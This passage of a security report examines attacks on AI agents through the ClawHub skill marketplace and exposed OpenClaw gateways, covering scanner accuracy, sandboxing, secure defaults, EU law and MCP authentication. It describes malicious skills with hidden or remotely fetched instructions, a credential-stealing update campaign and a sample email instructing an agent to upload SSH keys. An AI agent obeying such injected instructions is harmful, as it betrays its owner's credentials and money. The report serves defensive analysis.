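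In June, ClawHub began scanning every new skill version with ClawScan before listing it. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan receives results from VirusTotal, ClawHub's rule-based scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions, excessive access and mismatches between a skill's purpose and its behaviour. A language model uses these results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, to classify the version as clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone cannot block a skill. ClawHub blocks versions classified as malicious and keeps suspicious ones available with a warning. Each listing has a Skill Card, ClawHub's summary of who published the skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

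In a May 31 snapshot of 67,453 skills, ClawScan rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3%, or 206 skills, malicious. The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Only 468 skills had flags from all three, and 81.9% of flagged skills had a flag from just one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, and SkillSpector flagged only 14. No scanner had flagged 50 of the malicious skills, so ClawScan must have relied on the other evidence for those.

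OpenClaw and NVIDIA say the scanners disagree because VirusTotal finds known malware in files, while SkillSpector finds instructions that give an agent too much power. The pattern among the malicious skills supports this. But a scanner with many false alarms would also disagree with the others, and the dataset is not enough to separate the two explanations because its labels come from a language model (GPT-5.5 in nearly every case). Some flags were clearly reasonable. ClawScan marked a skill for controlling Roku televisions as suspicious because it contained poorly disclosed ways to send it commands, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it.

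By November, the public audit combined SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's own analysis. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates a skill's risk level, meaning how much power it has, from its audit status, meaning the recommended action for the reader. A skill that publishes blog posts might show medium risk and "Review" even if no one suspects its author. That page no longer has a separate section for VirusTotal, whose results OpenClaw describes elsewhere as telemetry that does not replace ClawScan's analysis.

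Users can report skills, and OpenClaw can place a publisher under a moderation hold, which may hide their existing listings and make new ones hidden at first. ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and may act against an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. The audit software is public, and OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) lets operators run several scanners on a skill before they install it.

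### Five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked

Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the marketplace's main defences. Unit 42's researchers read the skills' instructions, followed the links in them and compared the servers the skills contacted with those from earlier campaigns.

Two of the five skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a website for following financial markets. They used the fake-prerequisite trick from ClawHavoc to install a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. ClawHub's audit had passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third skill, omnicogg, delivered similar malware from a server also used in the earlier campaign. The skill's author had made one file hard for scanners to process, and VirusTotal returned a clean result.

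The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, which the publisher could change at any time, and recommended them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

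Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The omnicogg case reflects worst on ClawHub, because the security company JFrog had publicly described that skill in March and it was still available in mid-May. The TradingView skills are weaker evidence of slow removal, since their publisher uploaded them only on May 17, but they show that the scanners could miss a nearly exact copy of the best-known attack on the marketplace. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the five cannot be used to calculate a miss rate.

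Scanners generally have trouble with material they cannot fully read, harmful steps that resemble ordinary setup, and skills that work as advertised but benefit someone other than the user. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), a report on an April scan of ClawHub, describes the last kind as attacks that get past defences "through the functionality itself". A search for malicious code would have missed the problem with money-radar, which a person would probably have noticed by asking how its author earned money.

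ClawHub began rejecting skills that contain compiled Python files after Tencent's scanner proved unable to read them. It will keep rejecting these skills until Tencent ships a fix.

### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner can miss malicious skills or flag harmless ones, and when malicious skills are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged skills are harmless. Suppose 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will flag 90 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged skills are malicious.

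The scan is still worth running because a clean result lowers the chance of installing a malicious skill from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940 (10 of the 9,415 unflagged skills are malicious). But a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would remove more than five harmless skills for each malicious one.

The best source for measured error rates is *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). It tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, running each scanner with up to three language models. The table applies some of the results to the same marketplace, where 1% of skills are malicious.

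| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms on harmless skills | Share of flagged skills that would be malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| The same, but catching everything | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| The same, but with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 13% |
| Tencent's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 9% |
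| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 4% |

Cutting a scanner's false-alarm rate to 1% triples the share of flagged skills that are malicious, while catching the last 10% of malicious skills barely changes that share. In an extreme case, ClawHub's own rule-based scanner raised no false alarms in the test but caught only 7.4% of malicious skills, so it is safe to use for automatic blocking but nearly useless as the only check.

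Many false alarms occurred because scanners treated access to a password or key as a sign of theft. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent an API key to the calling service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. When scanners that used a language model missed a harmful skill, they had usually detected the harmful part but rated it too low to block the skill, or classified it as harmless or outside their task.

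These rates probably overstate how well the scanners work. Most of the malicious skills in the test were synthetic, built around a limited set of attack patterns. When Yang and colleagues tried skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 on a separate collection of 154 malicious skills, it missed about 71% of them, compared with 7% in the main test. Better instructions to the model sharply reduced false alarms in most settings, but with them Qwen3.6 missed slightly more of the skills in that collection.

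Verdicts also varied between identical runs. Over three runs on one set of skills from real marketplaces, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57% of the skills and Tencent's scanner on 64%. ClawHub's final verdict comes from ClawScan, which Yang and colleagues did not test, so ClawScan's error rate could be higher or lower than that of the scanners it draws on.

A scanner that is more cautious about raising alarms can give moderators a manageable queue. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a detector set to raise an alarm only at a score that had produced no false alarms in earlier tests. The detector flagged 101 of 30,228 ClawHub skills, and the researchers confirmed 48 as malicious. Nearly half the alarms were real, compared with 15% in the worked example, but the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

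By contrast, Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector without a language model over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files for their company's agents. They read all 276 serious findings and found nothing malicious. The same scanner blocked 9 of 10 bad skills planted as a test, which suggests that the company's own files contained nothing malicious for it to find. People who see warnings like these every day may stop reading them, and *Context Matters* raises the same concern about trust in marketplaces.

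Human review would catch some of what scanners miss, but people also disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues reread the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and judged only 95 malicious and 34 harmless. Most of the remaining cases depended on whether the skill's author had meant to cause harm, which is often impossible to establish from the files.

### What can change after a clean scan

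A scan at publication covers only the files that exist at that moment, so it cannot check instructions that a skill fetches each time it runs. Snyk found such remote loading in 21% of confirmed malicious skills, about seven times the rate on ClawHub as a whole. Daily rescans do not solve the problem, because the skill's files have not changed.

A publisher can also issue a harmful update. In August 2026, the security company Zenity described a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied real skills under similar names, left the copies harmless while people installed them, and later added instructions to steal credentials. Even a line-by-line review of the first version would not have caught this, because the harmful instructions were not there yet. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports over 1.7 million installs for one family of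 these skills. Zenity stresses that this is a count of downloads, not victims.

Pinning a skill keeps later updates from reaching the agent until the operator chooses to install them. The operator records the exact version they checked and installs only that one. A version number alone is a weak pin, because a marketplace or an intruder could put different files under the same number. If the operator also records the content hash, the installer can refuse files that do not match it.

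But the installer has to make the comparison. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) records that until version 2026.4.8, released in April, OpenClaw could install ClawHub plugins without enforcing these integrity checks.

Pinning holds back security fixes along with malicious updates. It also doesn't control instructions that a skill fetches from a remote server. A pinned copy of money-radar would have kept fetching whatever list its publisher had posted that day. Operators of such skills have to block the connection or trust the server.

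Another approach is to run the skill and watch what it does. Zenity (2026) launched a free service that does this in a contained environment. Such testing can reveal instructions that don't arrive until run time, but it shows only what the skill did during the test. Although Zenity sells agent security, OpenClaw and NVIDIA also describe this testing as the most accurate signal available, and as expensive at the scale of a marketplace.

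### Open publication or review before listing

ClawHub's original open policy had advantages. Somebody can publish a skill for a new service on the afternoon it launches. Openness also makes room for skills that almost nobody needs, such as one for a local bus timetable, which a paid reviewer might never reach. And it limits the marketplace operator's power to reject a competitor's work or a tool it dislikes. That concern has some basis, because ClawHub's malicious verdicts include a browser automation skill that openly promoted ways around websites' bot detection, and bypassing bot detection need not harm the person who installs the skill.

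A skill is only a folder of files, which is the best answer to the worry about gatekeepers. An author whom ClawHub rejects can still publish the folder on GitHub, and operators can install it from there. A marketplace that declines to list a skill therefore has much less power than a phone maker that blocks an app. Speed is also a weaker argument against review than it seems, because fast publication in the first weeks helped criminals too and left each user to do the checking that ClawHub had skipped.

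Supporters of reviewing skills before they are listed can point out that a careful reviewer would have caught a typical ClawHavoc skill before anyone installed it. An hour of one reviewer's work can also protect thousands of users, few of whom would have known what to look for.

Defenders of open publication reply that review takes a lot of work and covers only one version of a skill. OpenClaw wrote in June that it was scanning thousands of published events a day. Reviewing 2,000 a day at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. A skill can also change after it is approved, and the approval may make users less careful with it.

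Other marketplaces, both reviewed and open, have had security problems. *ClawHub Security Signals* summarises several studies of them. A study of over 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa found that vetting was weak and that developers could change what a skill did after approval by changing the server behind it. Browser-extension stores kept listing extensions that closely resembled ones they had already found to break the rules. Among open marketplaces, researchers collected 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the main registries for JavaScript, Python and Ruby code. Malicious PyPI packages remained available from mirror sites after they were discovered. None of these studies compares the risk per installation between open and reviewed stores, so they don't show which policy is safer.

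Anyone with a suitable account can still submit a skill to ClawHub, but automated checks now determine whether it appears. One option is to have a person also read every skill with a suspicious download. Snyk's check for these downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills in February, and it also flagged every skill that Snyk had confirmed as malicious. At 2,000 submissions a day and 15 minutes per flagged skill, this would take about seven reviewers.

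A project of OpenClaw's size can manage that, and it would probably have stopped the TradingView skills. It would not have stopped money-radar or letssendit, and attackers would adapt. Reviewers would also have to check updates as carefully as new skills, or the campaign on skills.sh would work just as well on ClawHub.

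## Secure defaults inside the framework

Marketplace checks do not stop strangers from using an exposed gateway. Preventing that is up to the framework's developers, who choose the defaults. Defaults are secure if a first-time operator who accepts every suggestion ends up with a working system that strangers cannot use.

"Every suggestion" covers the installer's prefilled answers, the first command in the project's guide and any Compose file the project supplies, since a beginner has no reason to trust one of these less than another. "Working" matters because a gateway that accepts no connections is safe, but its owner will soon open it with the first command they find in a web search.

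One way to test a framework's defaults is to install it on a rented server without a firewall, accept the settings it proposes, and send a request without credentials from another network. The server should refuse the request, and the operator should still be able to use the agent from their own laptop. Letta's first Docker command fails this test because it leaves the password check off. OpenClaw passes when installed directly on a computer. The Compose file it shipped in March also passes, but strangers can reach the login page and only the generated token keeps them out.

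OpenClaw is a good example because it now has most of the recommended measures. The advice to operators in its documentation is "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". That is mostly true of the risk from strangers on the network, but much less true of the risk from malicious messages and skills.

### Closing the port and generating the secret

The first measure is to bind to loopback, which is enough for someone who uses the agent on the machine where it runs. The second is to have the installer generate a long random token, save it and pass it to the local programs that need it, so the operator may never have to type it. Each installation has its own token, so a leak from one doesn't open the others, as a shared example password would.

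OpenClaw arrived at this default partly by accident. Until late January 2026, the gateway turned authentication off if the operator had set neither a token nor a password. OpenClaw (2026) says in its notes for version 2026.2.12 that installation now generates a token "to prevent launchd restart loops". Presumably the gateway would not start without a token, and launchd, the macOS program that restarts background services when they stop, kept trying to start it again.

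A week later, the release notes for version 2026.2.19 (OpenClaw, 2026) described a gateway that falls back to token authentication when it finds no usable setting, then generates a token at start-up and saves it. This protects more people than a change to the installer because it also covers old installations when their owners upgrade. An operator who wants an open gateway on loopback must now set the authentication mode to "none".

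The third measure is to fail closed, or refuse to start or serve when a protection is missing. OpenClaw blocked wide binds without authentication before the January exposures, but according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, the check originally tested only whether the authentication mode was "none". A gateway in token mode with no token could therefore have passed. Since January 26 the check has required an actual token or password.

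Refusing to start is better than printing a warning, because operators usually watch a program when they first start it but rarely read its log afterwards. OpenClaw also stops for smaller mistakes. If the configuration refers to a password stored elsewhere and the gateway can't read it, OpenClaw stops instead of trying another credential. Version 2026.2.19 also refuses to start if the operator has reused the gateway's token for webhooks, the addresses through which outside services send it events. Otherwise, a service that only needed to announce new mail would have a token that gives access to the whole gateway.

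The fourth measure, rejecting blank and example secrets, came later and appears in OpenClaw's September documentation but not in the July version. Under the documented rules, the gateway would still start with a one-letter token. A minimum length check at start-up would catch short tokens and most of the placeholders that OpenClaw now lists individually.

### A safe way in from outside

An operator who can't reach the agent from a phone or a second computer will probably change the bind address to accept connections from other devices, so a secure default needs to come with an easy alternative for remote access. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* lists five arrangements and recommends the narrowest one that meets the operator's needs.

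For one person, the runbook suggests keeping the gateway on loopback and using an SSH tunnel or Tailscale Serve. On a private network of known devices, a wider bind with a firewall can be justified, and an organisation with its own login system can put an identity-checking proxy in front of the gateway. The runbook describes direct exposure to the public internet as rare and high-risk, and calls for encryption, rate limits, sandboxed sessions and a proxy that checks identity.

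The runbook also tells operators to relax one control at a time and, after each change, confirm that an authorised connection succeeds and an unauthorised one fails. Testing the unauthorised connection is easy to forget, and it would have exposed the probable mistake in the Agents Cookbook tutorial for Letta. If a gateway turns out to be open, the runbook tells operators to return it to loopback, turn off direct messages, block commands and replace the secrets for the gateway and its connected accounts.

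### Names and audits

OpenClaw begins the names of many risky settings with "dangerous" or "dangerously". Some of these settings let chat channels recognise people by name, for example, and others loosen the sandbox's container. Because the warning is in the setting's name, it remains when someone copies the line into a tutorial without the surrounding explanation. OpenClaw later added a start-up warning that appears when such settings are on.

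Some of the setting names are misleading, though. Setting `security="full"` and `ask="off"` lets the agent run any command on the host without asking, but a reader could easily take "full" to mean full protection rather than full access. The bind setting "lan" is misleading in much the same way.

`openclaw security audit` checks an existing installation for problems such as open chat channels, weak tokens and readable credential files. The command existed under its earlier name by January 25, the day MITRE gives for the discovery of the open panels. The operators of those panels could therefore already check for authentication problems, but they had to know about the command and run it.

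The audit also has a "--fix" option that restricts open group chats to approved senders, turns the removal of secrets from logs back on and tightens file permissions. It does not narrow the bind, add a password or turn on the sandbox. Some of this caution is justified, because automatically changing the bind could cut off an operator who is connected remotely. But an operator who sees the fix finish may believe that it has closed the port.

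The table separates what OpenClaw had before the exposures from what followed.

| Measure | By late January 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback bind on a direct installation | Very probably the default | Unchanged |
| Refusal to start on a wider bind without authentication | Present | Since January 26, requires an actual secret |
| Generated token | Authentication off if the operator set no secret | At installation from 2026.2.12, and at start-up from 2026.2.19 |
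| Rejection of example secrets | No sign of it | In the documentation by September |
| Security audit | Present | Since 2026.2.19, reports web APIs without authentication |
| Tool sandbox | Available | Still optional in July |

Binding to loopback did not prevent the January exposures because a reverse proxy could forward outside traffic to the loopback address. The framework also needed a secret that existed even if the operator did not think to set one, and OpenClaw had added one within about four weeks. OpenClaw (2026) closed a related gap in a March beta by removing a fallback that had let in callers on the same machine without the configured token.

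### What a sandbox adds to a password

Authentication stops strangers from giving the agent orders, but it doesn't block harmful instructions that come from a source the owner has allowed. Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise their mail, and one message contains an instruction to upload the owner's SSH keys. The gateway accepts the owner's request because the owner has logged in. A skill that the owner installed can also contain harmful instructions that authentication won't block.

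A sandbox limits the damage in that case. OpenClaw's gateway stays on the host, while tools such as the shell and the file editor run in a container that normally can't see the owner's files. If the model obeys the message, the command searches the container for SSH keys and finds none. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", but says it materially limits access "when the model does something dumb". Zhang and colleagues found that sandboxing stopped infection in their tests of a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, and they recommend turning sandboxing on by default.

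A sandbox cannot replace the password, because a stranger with operator access could still use the agent's mail and chat accounts without touching the host's files. The stranger could also turn the sandbox off, as the first of February's browser attacks did.

OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default. When no sandbox is available, commands run on the host under the default automatic setting, but fail if an operator explicitly sent them to a sandbox. OpenClaw's *tool permissions* describes a separate setup in which the whole gateway runs in a container. This protects the host's files, but the agent's tools share the container with the gateway.

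Turning the sandbox on for everyone would conflict with the "working" half of the test. The built-in sandboxes need Docker or Podman, which many laptops don't have. By default the sandbox also hides the agent's usual workspace, so a request to tidy a folder would fail until the operator granted access. An owner whose first request fails will probably look for the setting that turns the sandbox off.

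OpenClaw's "non-main" setting, explained in its *sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, is a compromise that runs the owner's main session on the host and other sessions in the sandbox. Its protection depends on a second setting, which controls how direct messages are assigned to sessions. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into the main session so that a conversation can continue across devices. A friend whom the owner has approved would therefore talk to the unsandboxed agent. The runbook avoids this by giving each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's command-line setup now applies that setting when the operator has not chosen one.

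The compromise still leaves the owner's session exposed to malicious mail and web pages. OpenClaw suggests using a separate "reader agent" with few or no tools to summarise untrusted material for the main agent. A malicious instruction may survive in the summary, but the agent that reads the original can't act on it.

For a personal agent, the "non-main" sandbox mode with separate sessions would be a better default than no sandbox, at least where the installer finds Docker or Podman. For an agent that several people can message, the sandbox should be on for every session, because those users have less need for the owner's files.

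### The cost of asking permission

A framework can also limit an agent by requiring the owner to approve each command. The operator in Zhang and colleagues' survey who loosened the setting had been spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals. At ten seconds each, that would be 120 to 180 approvals a day, and few people would read the later ones as carefully as the first.

Zhang and colleagues also found 14 GitHub issues about faults in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, an operator chose "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the user's name, and the system recorded permission for the shell that ran it. The shell can run any other command, so that click effectively ended the approvals. The issues show how a prompt can fail even when the owner answers it sensibly. They come from people who had trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how many operators give up.

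Accounts differ on OpenClaw's original setting. According to the outside analysis of February's code, tools required human confirmation by default. Zhang and colleagues, who tested a March version, describe a default with no second check, and by July OpenClaw's documentation described running commands without prompts as the chosen default for a trusted owner. Either the project removed the prompts or the analysis was wrong. An error is possible because the guide in that analysis began as AI-generated summaries.

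A sandbox is a better default than approval prompts because it doesn't interrupt users during ordinary work. Prompts are still useful for rare actions that a sandbox can't contain, such as sending money or deleting a mailbox.

### Four earlier changes of default

Databases and programming tools had the same problem years before agents did. MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch all store data for other programs, and early versions of each listened on every network interface without a password. Jupyter Notebook, which runs code from a web page, normally listened only on loopback but had no login.

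MongoDB made loopback its default bind address in two steps, first in the official Linux packages with version 2.6 in 2014, then in every build with version 3.6 in 2017. In February 2015, students at Saarland University found 39,890 open MongoDB databases. Early in 2017, attackers erased the data on more than 27,000 servers and left ransom notes. In 2020, more than two years after the second change, another attacker left ransom notes on 22,900 databases without passwords. By early 2026, the security company Flare found only about 3,100 servers open to anyone, among more than 208,500 reachable from the internet.

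Redis introduced "protected mode" in version 3.2, released in May 2016. In this mode, a server with no password and no configured listening address answers other machines only with an error explaining how to configure it. On an open server, an intruder could make Redis write an SSH key to disk and then log in. In July 2016, Risk Based Security counted about 30,000 open servers, 6,338 of which showed signs of a break-in. Censys still found 39,405 Redis services without authentication in 2022, and Wiz put the figure at about 60,000 in October 2025.

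Since version 2.0, released in 2015, Elasticsearch has by default accepted connections only from the machine it runs on. Some 35,000 clusters were still reachable from the internet in January 2017, when attackers wiped thousands of them. Until May 2019, Elastic sold password protection as a paid feature, so operators of the free version had to build their own. Version 8.0, released in February 2022, generates a password and encryption certificates on first start. A few months later, the security company Secureworks found ransom notes in more than 1,200 Elasticsearch databases.

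Jupyter Notebook 4.3, released in December 2016, generates a token at each start and opens the browser with the token already in the address, so a local user hardly notices the login. Attackers have used open notebooks to mine cryptocurrency. In 2022 the security company Aqua recorded ransomware on a decoy notebook. In a quick search, Aqua found only a few hundred open notebooks, some of which may also have been decoys.

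| Software | Change of default | Open systems before or soon after | Open systems later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Loopback, 2014 and 2017 | 39,890 (2015) | About 3,100 (2026) |
| Redis | Protected mode, 2016 | About 30,000 (2016) | 39,405 (2022), about 60,000 (2025) |
| Elasticsearch | Loopback, 2015; password, 2022 | About 35,000 reachable, with or without a password (2017) | No comparable count |
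| Jupyter Notebook | Token, 2016 | No count | A few hundred (2022) |

These figures come from different scanners and don't form a proper series. Differences between scanners can't easily explain a fall as large as MongoDB's, about 92%, but the new default is not the only possible cause. Repeated extortion drove some owners to act, and many moved to hosted databases that require a login. Wider use of Redis may explain some of the rise in its open servers, even if each new server was less likely to be open. But about 18% of the Redis servers Wiz found were open, compared with 11% in Censys's earlier count, so growth in exposed servers alone doesn't explain the rise.

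Containers probably explain part of the difference. The official Redis image turns protected mode off so that other containers can connect, and its documentation warns that publishing the port then opens the server to anyone. But MongoDB's official image also listens on every interface and requires no login unless the operator sets one, so containers can't explain the whole difference.

Old installations stay open because a new default usually applies only to new ones. Many servers never receive the update. On those that do, the package manager normally keeps the existing configuration file, including any address set in it. People also keep copying old tutorials and starting old container images. OpenClaw's start-up rule protects some old installations, because the gateway generates the missing token after an upgrade, but it has no effect on those that are never upgraded.

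### Objections to stricter defaults

Stricter defaults break working systems, as Langflow's users found when turning off automatic login risked locking them out. The restart loops on macOS suggest that OpenClaw had a similar problem. In both cases, the software could fix most of the problem itself. A program that won't start without a token can generate one, and a program that needs a password for an existing account can prompt for it before the upgrade.

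Some secure defaults are too strict. Version 2026.2.19 of OpenClaw blocked unencrypted connections to any other machine. By July, OpenClaw allowed them again for private addresses and Tailscale names, probably because hardly anyone has an encryption certificate for a home computer. The change was reasonable for Tailscale, which encrypts the traffic itself, but it leaves the token readable on a shared Wi-Fi network.

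Another objection is that users will switch the protection off. E2B's *openclaw gateway* does this for them with a script that turns off the approval of new devices. OpenClaw responded by making pairing work in browsers even over an unencrypted connection, so users no longer need to turn approval off. The setting in E2B's script no longer has any effect on current versions.

The project had less success with plugins, for which the default was safer in March than in July. In March, a beta began to block plugin installations when its scanner found dangerous code, unless the operator added the option "--dangerously-force-unsafe-install". By July, OpenClaw had dropped the built-in block, and the option did nothing. Operators can still supply their own program to approve or refuse each installation, but a first-time operator won't have one.

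The fact that some people remove a protection is still a weak argument against providing it, because the default applies to everyone who never opens the settings. An operator who turns a protection off has at least learned that it exists, and leaves a line in the configuration that an auditor can find.

An agent in a container may need to listen on all network interfaces, but for a personal agent, publishing the port only on the host's loopback address still keeps other machines out. On a hosting service, the provider's proxy has to reach the container from outside. Protection then depends entirely on the generated secret, so the image should refuse to serve without one. Redis illustrates the risk of removing a protection from an image for convenience and relying on a note in the documentation.

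### What European law will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) will make secure defaults a legal duty for most makers of software sold in the EU. Its first annex requires a "secure by default configuration" and a way to reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Under the annex, products must also protect against unauthorised access, for example through authentication, and limit their attack surface, including external interfaces.

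The Act requires the manufacturer to assess the product's risks and apply the requirements accordingly, but it doesn't mention measures such as loopback or generated tokens. Giving every visitor administrative rights would be very hard to defend under that rule. It is much less clear whether an optional sandbox is enough, because the manufacturer could argue that the product needs access to the owner's files.

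The Act entered into force in December 2024, but the duty on default configuration applies from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Free and open-source software is covered only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Charging for the software counts as commercial activity, and charging more for support than it costs to provide can count too, but accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not. Neither a hobbyist who publishes an agent framework nor a volunteer who contributes code to someone else's product therefore has a duty to provide safe defaults.

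The Act sets lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents. It doesn't have to meet the requirement for secure defaults, and the authorities can't fine it. OpenClaw's non-profit foundation looks like a steward, although its status would depend on how it earns and spends its money.

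A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would, as the manufacturer, be responsible for the defaults of the whole product, including the free components, and would have to check those components before using them. This gives companies a reason to send safer defaults back to the projects they rely on, but the projects don't have to accept them. Products already on the market before December 11, 2027 have to meet the Act's configuration requirement only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

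## Authentication and origin checks in the protocol

The developers of an agent framework can make only their own software safe by default, whereas a protocol's rules apply to every program that implements it. If one framework adds a login on its own, other people's clients may not be able to log in. If MCP required a login over HTTP, every conforming server would have to request a credential and every conforming client would have to be able to supply one.

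Nobody inspects a server before it goes online, so the rules take effect indirectly, mostly through the official software libraries and researchers who report violations as vulnerabilities. The wording matters to library developers and researchers because, in internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason, and OPTIONAL leaves the choice to the developer.

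### Two ways to connect

With stdio, the agent's software starts the MCP server as a child process, so there is no open port for outsiders to connect to. A login would add little, because the only caller is the program that started the server. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the two programs within the same trust boundary. The server may still need a key for the service behind it, such as GitHub, and normally reads that key from the environment variables it receives at startup. Stdio doesn't protect the operator from a malicious server, which runs with the operator's rights.

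With HTTP, the server runs independently and accepts requests from many clients at a single address, such as https://example.com/mcp. Online services have to work this way, and some local servers do too. Strangers may be able to reach such a server, and a web page in the owner's browser can reach it even if it listens only on loopback.

### An optional login since 2025

The first version of the specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to MCP's origins as a way to connect local tools. The March 2025 revision added rules based on OAuth 2.1, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password.

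The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" and specified that HTTP servers supporting it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the requirement when they call OAuth "mandatory" from that date. Every later revision has kept both "OPTIONAL" and "SHOULD".

The rules for servers that choose to have a login have become stricter. In June 2025 the project required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, and required servers to check that each token was meant for them. The November 2025 revision changed the preferred way for clients to identify themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 28, 2026 revision added a check on which authorization server had sent a response and tied each client's credentials to the server that issued them. In September, WorkOS (2026),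 which sells login software, described the July revision as current.

The table shows how binding the main rules for HTTP servers are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and *Streamable HTTP* (2026).

| What an HTTP server does | Wording in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support authorization | OPTIONAL |
| Follow the OAuth rules, if it supports authorization | SHOULD |
| "implement proper authentication for all connections" | SHOULD |
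| Bind only to localhost when running locally | SHOULD |
| Validate the Origin header | MUST |
| Answer an invalid Origin with a 403 error | MUST |
| Check that a token was issued for this server, if it supports authorization | MUST |

A server that lets anyone on the internet run commands can conform to MCP if its developer had a reason to skip the login, but not if it ignores the Origin header. The rules are stricter about malicious web pages than about strangers who connect directly, probably because an Origin check takes a few lines of code and doesn't affect clients outside a browser, while a login works only if the client supports it.

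### One OAuth connection, step by step

Suppose an operator wants their agent to read files through a company's MCP server at mcp.example.com. The agent's MCP client has to communicate with both that server and an authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens. The company can run the authorization server itself or use an outside provider.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with a 401 error that contains the address of a metadata document and can also name the permission needed, such as "files:read".
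2. The client downloads the document, which names the authorization server. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. In the preferred method, the client's ID is a web address from which the authorization server can download a description of the client.
4. The client makes up a random secret. It opens the authorization server's login page in the operator's browser and passes along a value derived from the secret and the address of the MCP server.
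5. The operator logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, normally, its issuer identifier, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
6. The client sends the code, the original secret and the MCP server's address to the authorization server, which returns an access token. Someone who intercepted the code could not exchange it without the secret.
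7. The client includes the token in every request. Before running a tool, the MCP server checks that the token is valid and that it was issued for mcp.example.com.

The check in step 7 stops anyone from using a token on a server other than the one it was issued for. If the agent also uses a weather server with a dishonest owner, that owner receives a token with each forecast request and could try it at mcp.example.com. The token was issued for the weather server, so mcp.example.com has to reject it. An MCP server also must not pass a client's token on to the service behind it, and needs a separate credential for that service.

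This works only if the authorization server records the intended MCP server in the token. Clients have to send the MCP server's address even to authorization servers that don't support recording it, but WorkOS wrote in September that both the address and the server's check were "still widely omitted".

The check also doesn't stop a thief who copies the token from the operator's machine and uses it at mcp.example.com. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that MCP's rules produce bearer tokens by default and proposes tying tokens to a key held in secure hardware. Ganesan has not built a full implementation.

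Unlike OpenClaw's shared token, OAuth also lets the server limit what each caller may do. If the agent later tries to change a file without permission, the MCP server should return a 403 error naming the missing permission, "files:write", and the client can ask the operator to approve it.

The whole sequence depends on the server refusing the first request in step 1. If the server returns its list of tools instead, nothing prompts the client to start a login.

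Servers that do use OAuth often implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The sample is not typical, because the researchers tested only servers that let unknown clients register automatically and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The July revision deprecated this registration method, though clients may still use it with authorization servers that don't support the newer one.

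### What the official libraries did by default

Most developers build on one of the project's official libraries instead of writing this code themselves, so a library's defaults can matter more than the specification.

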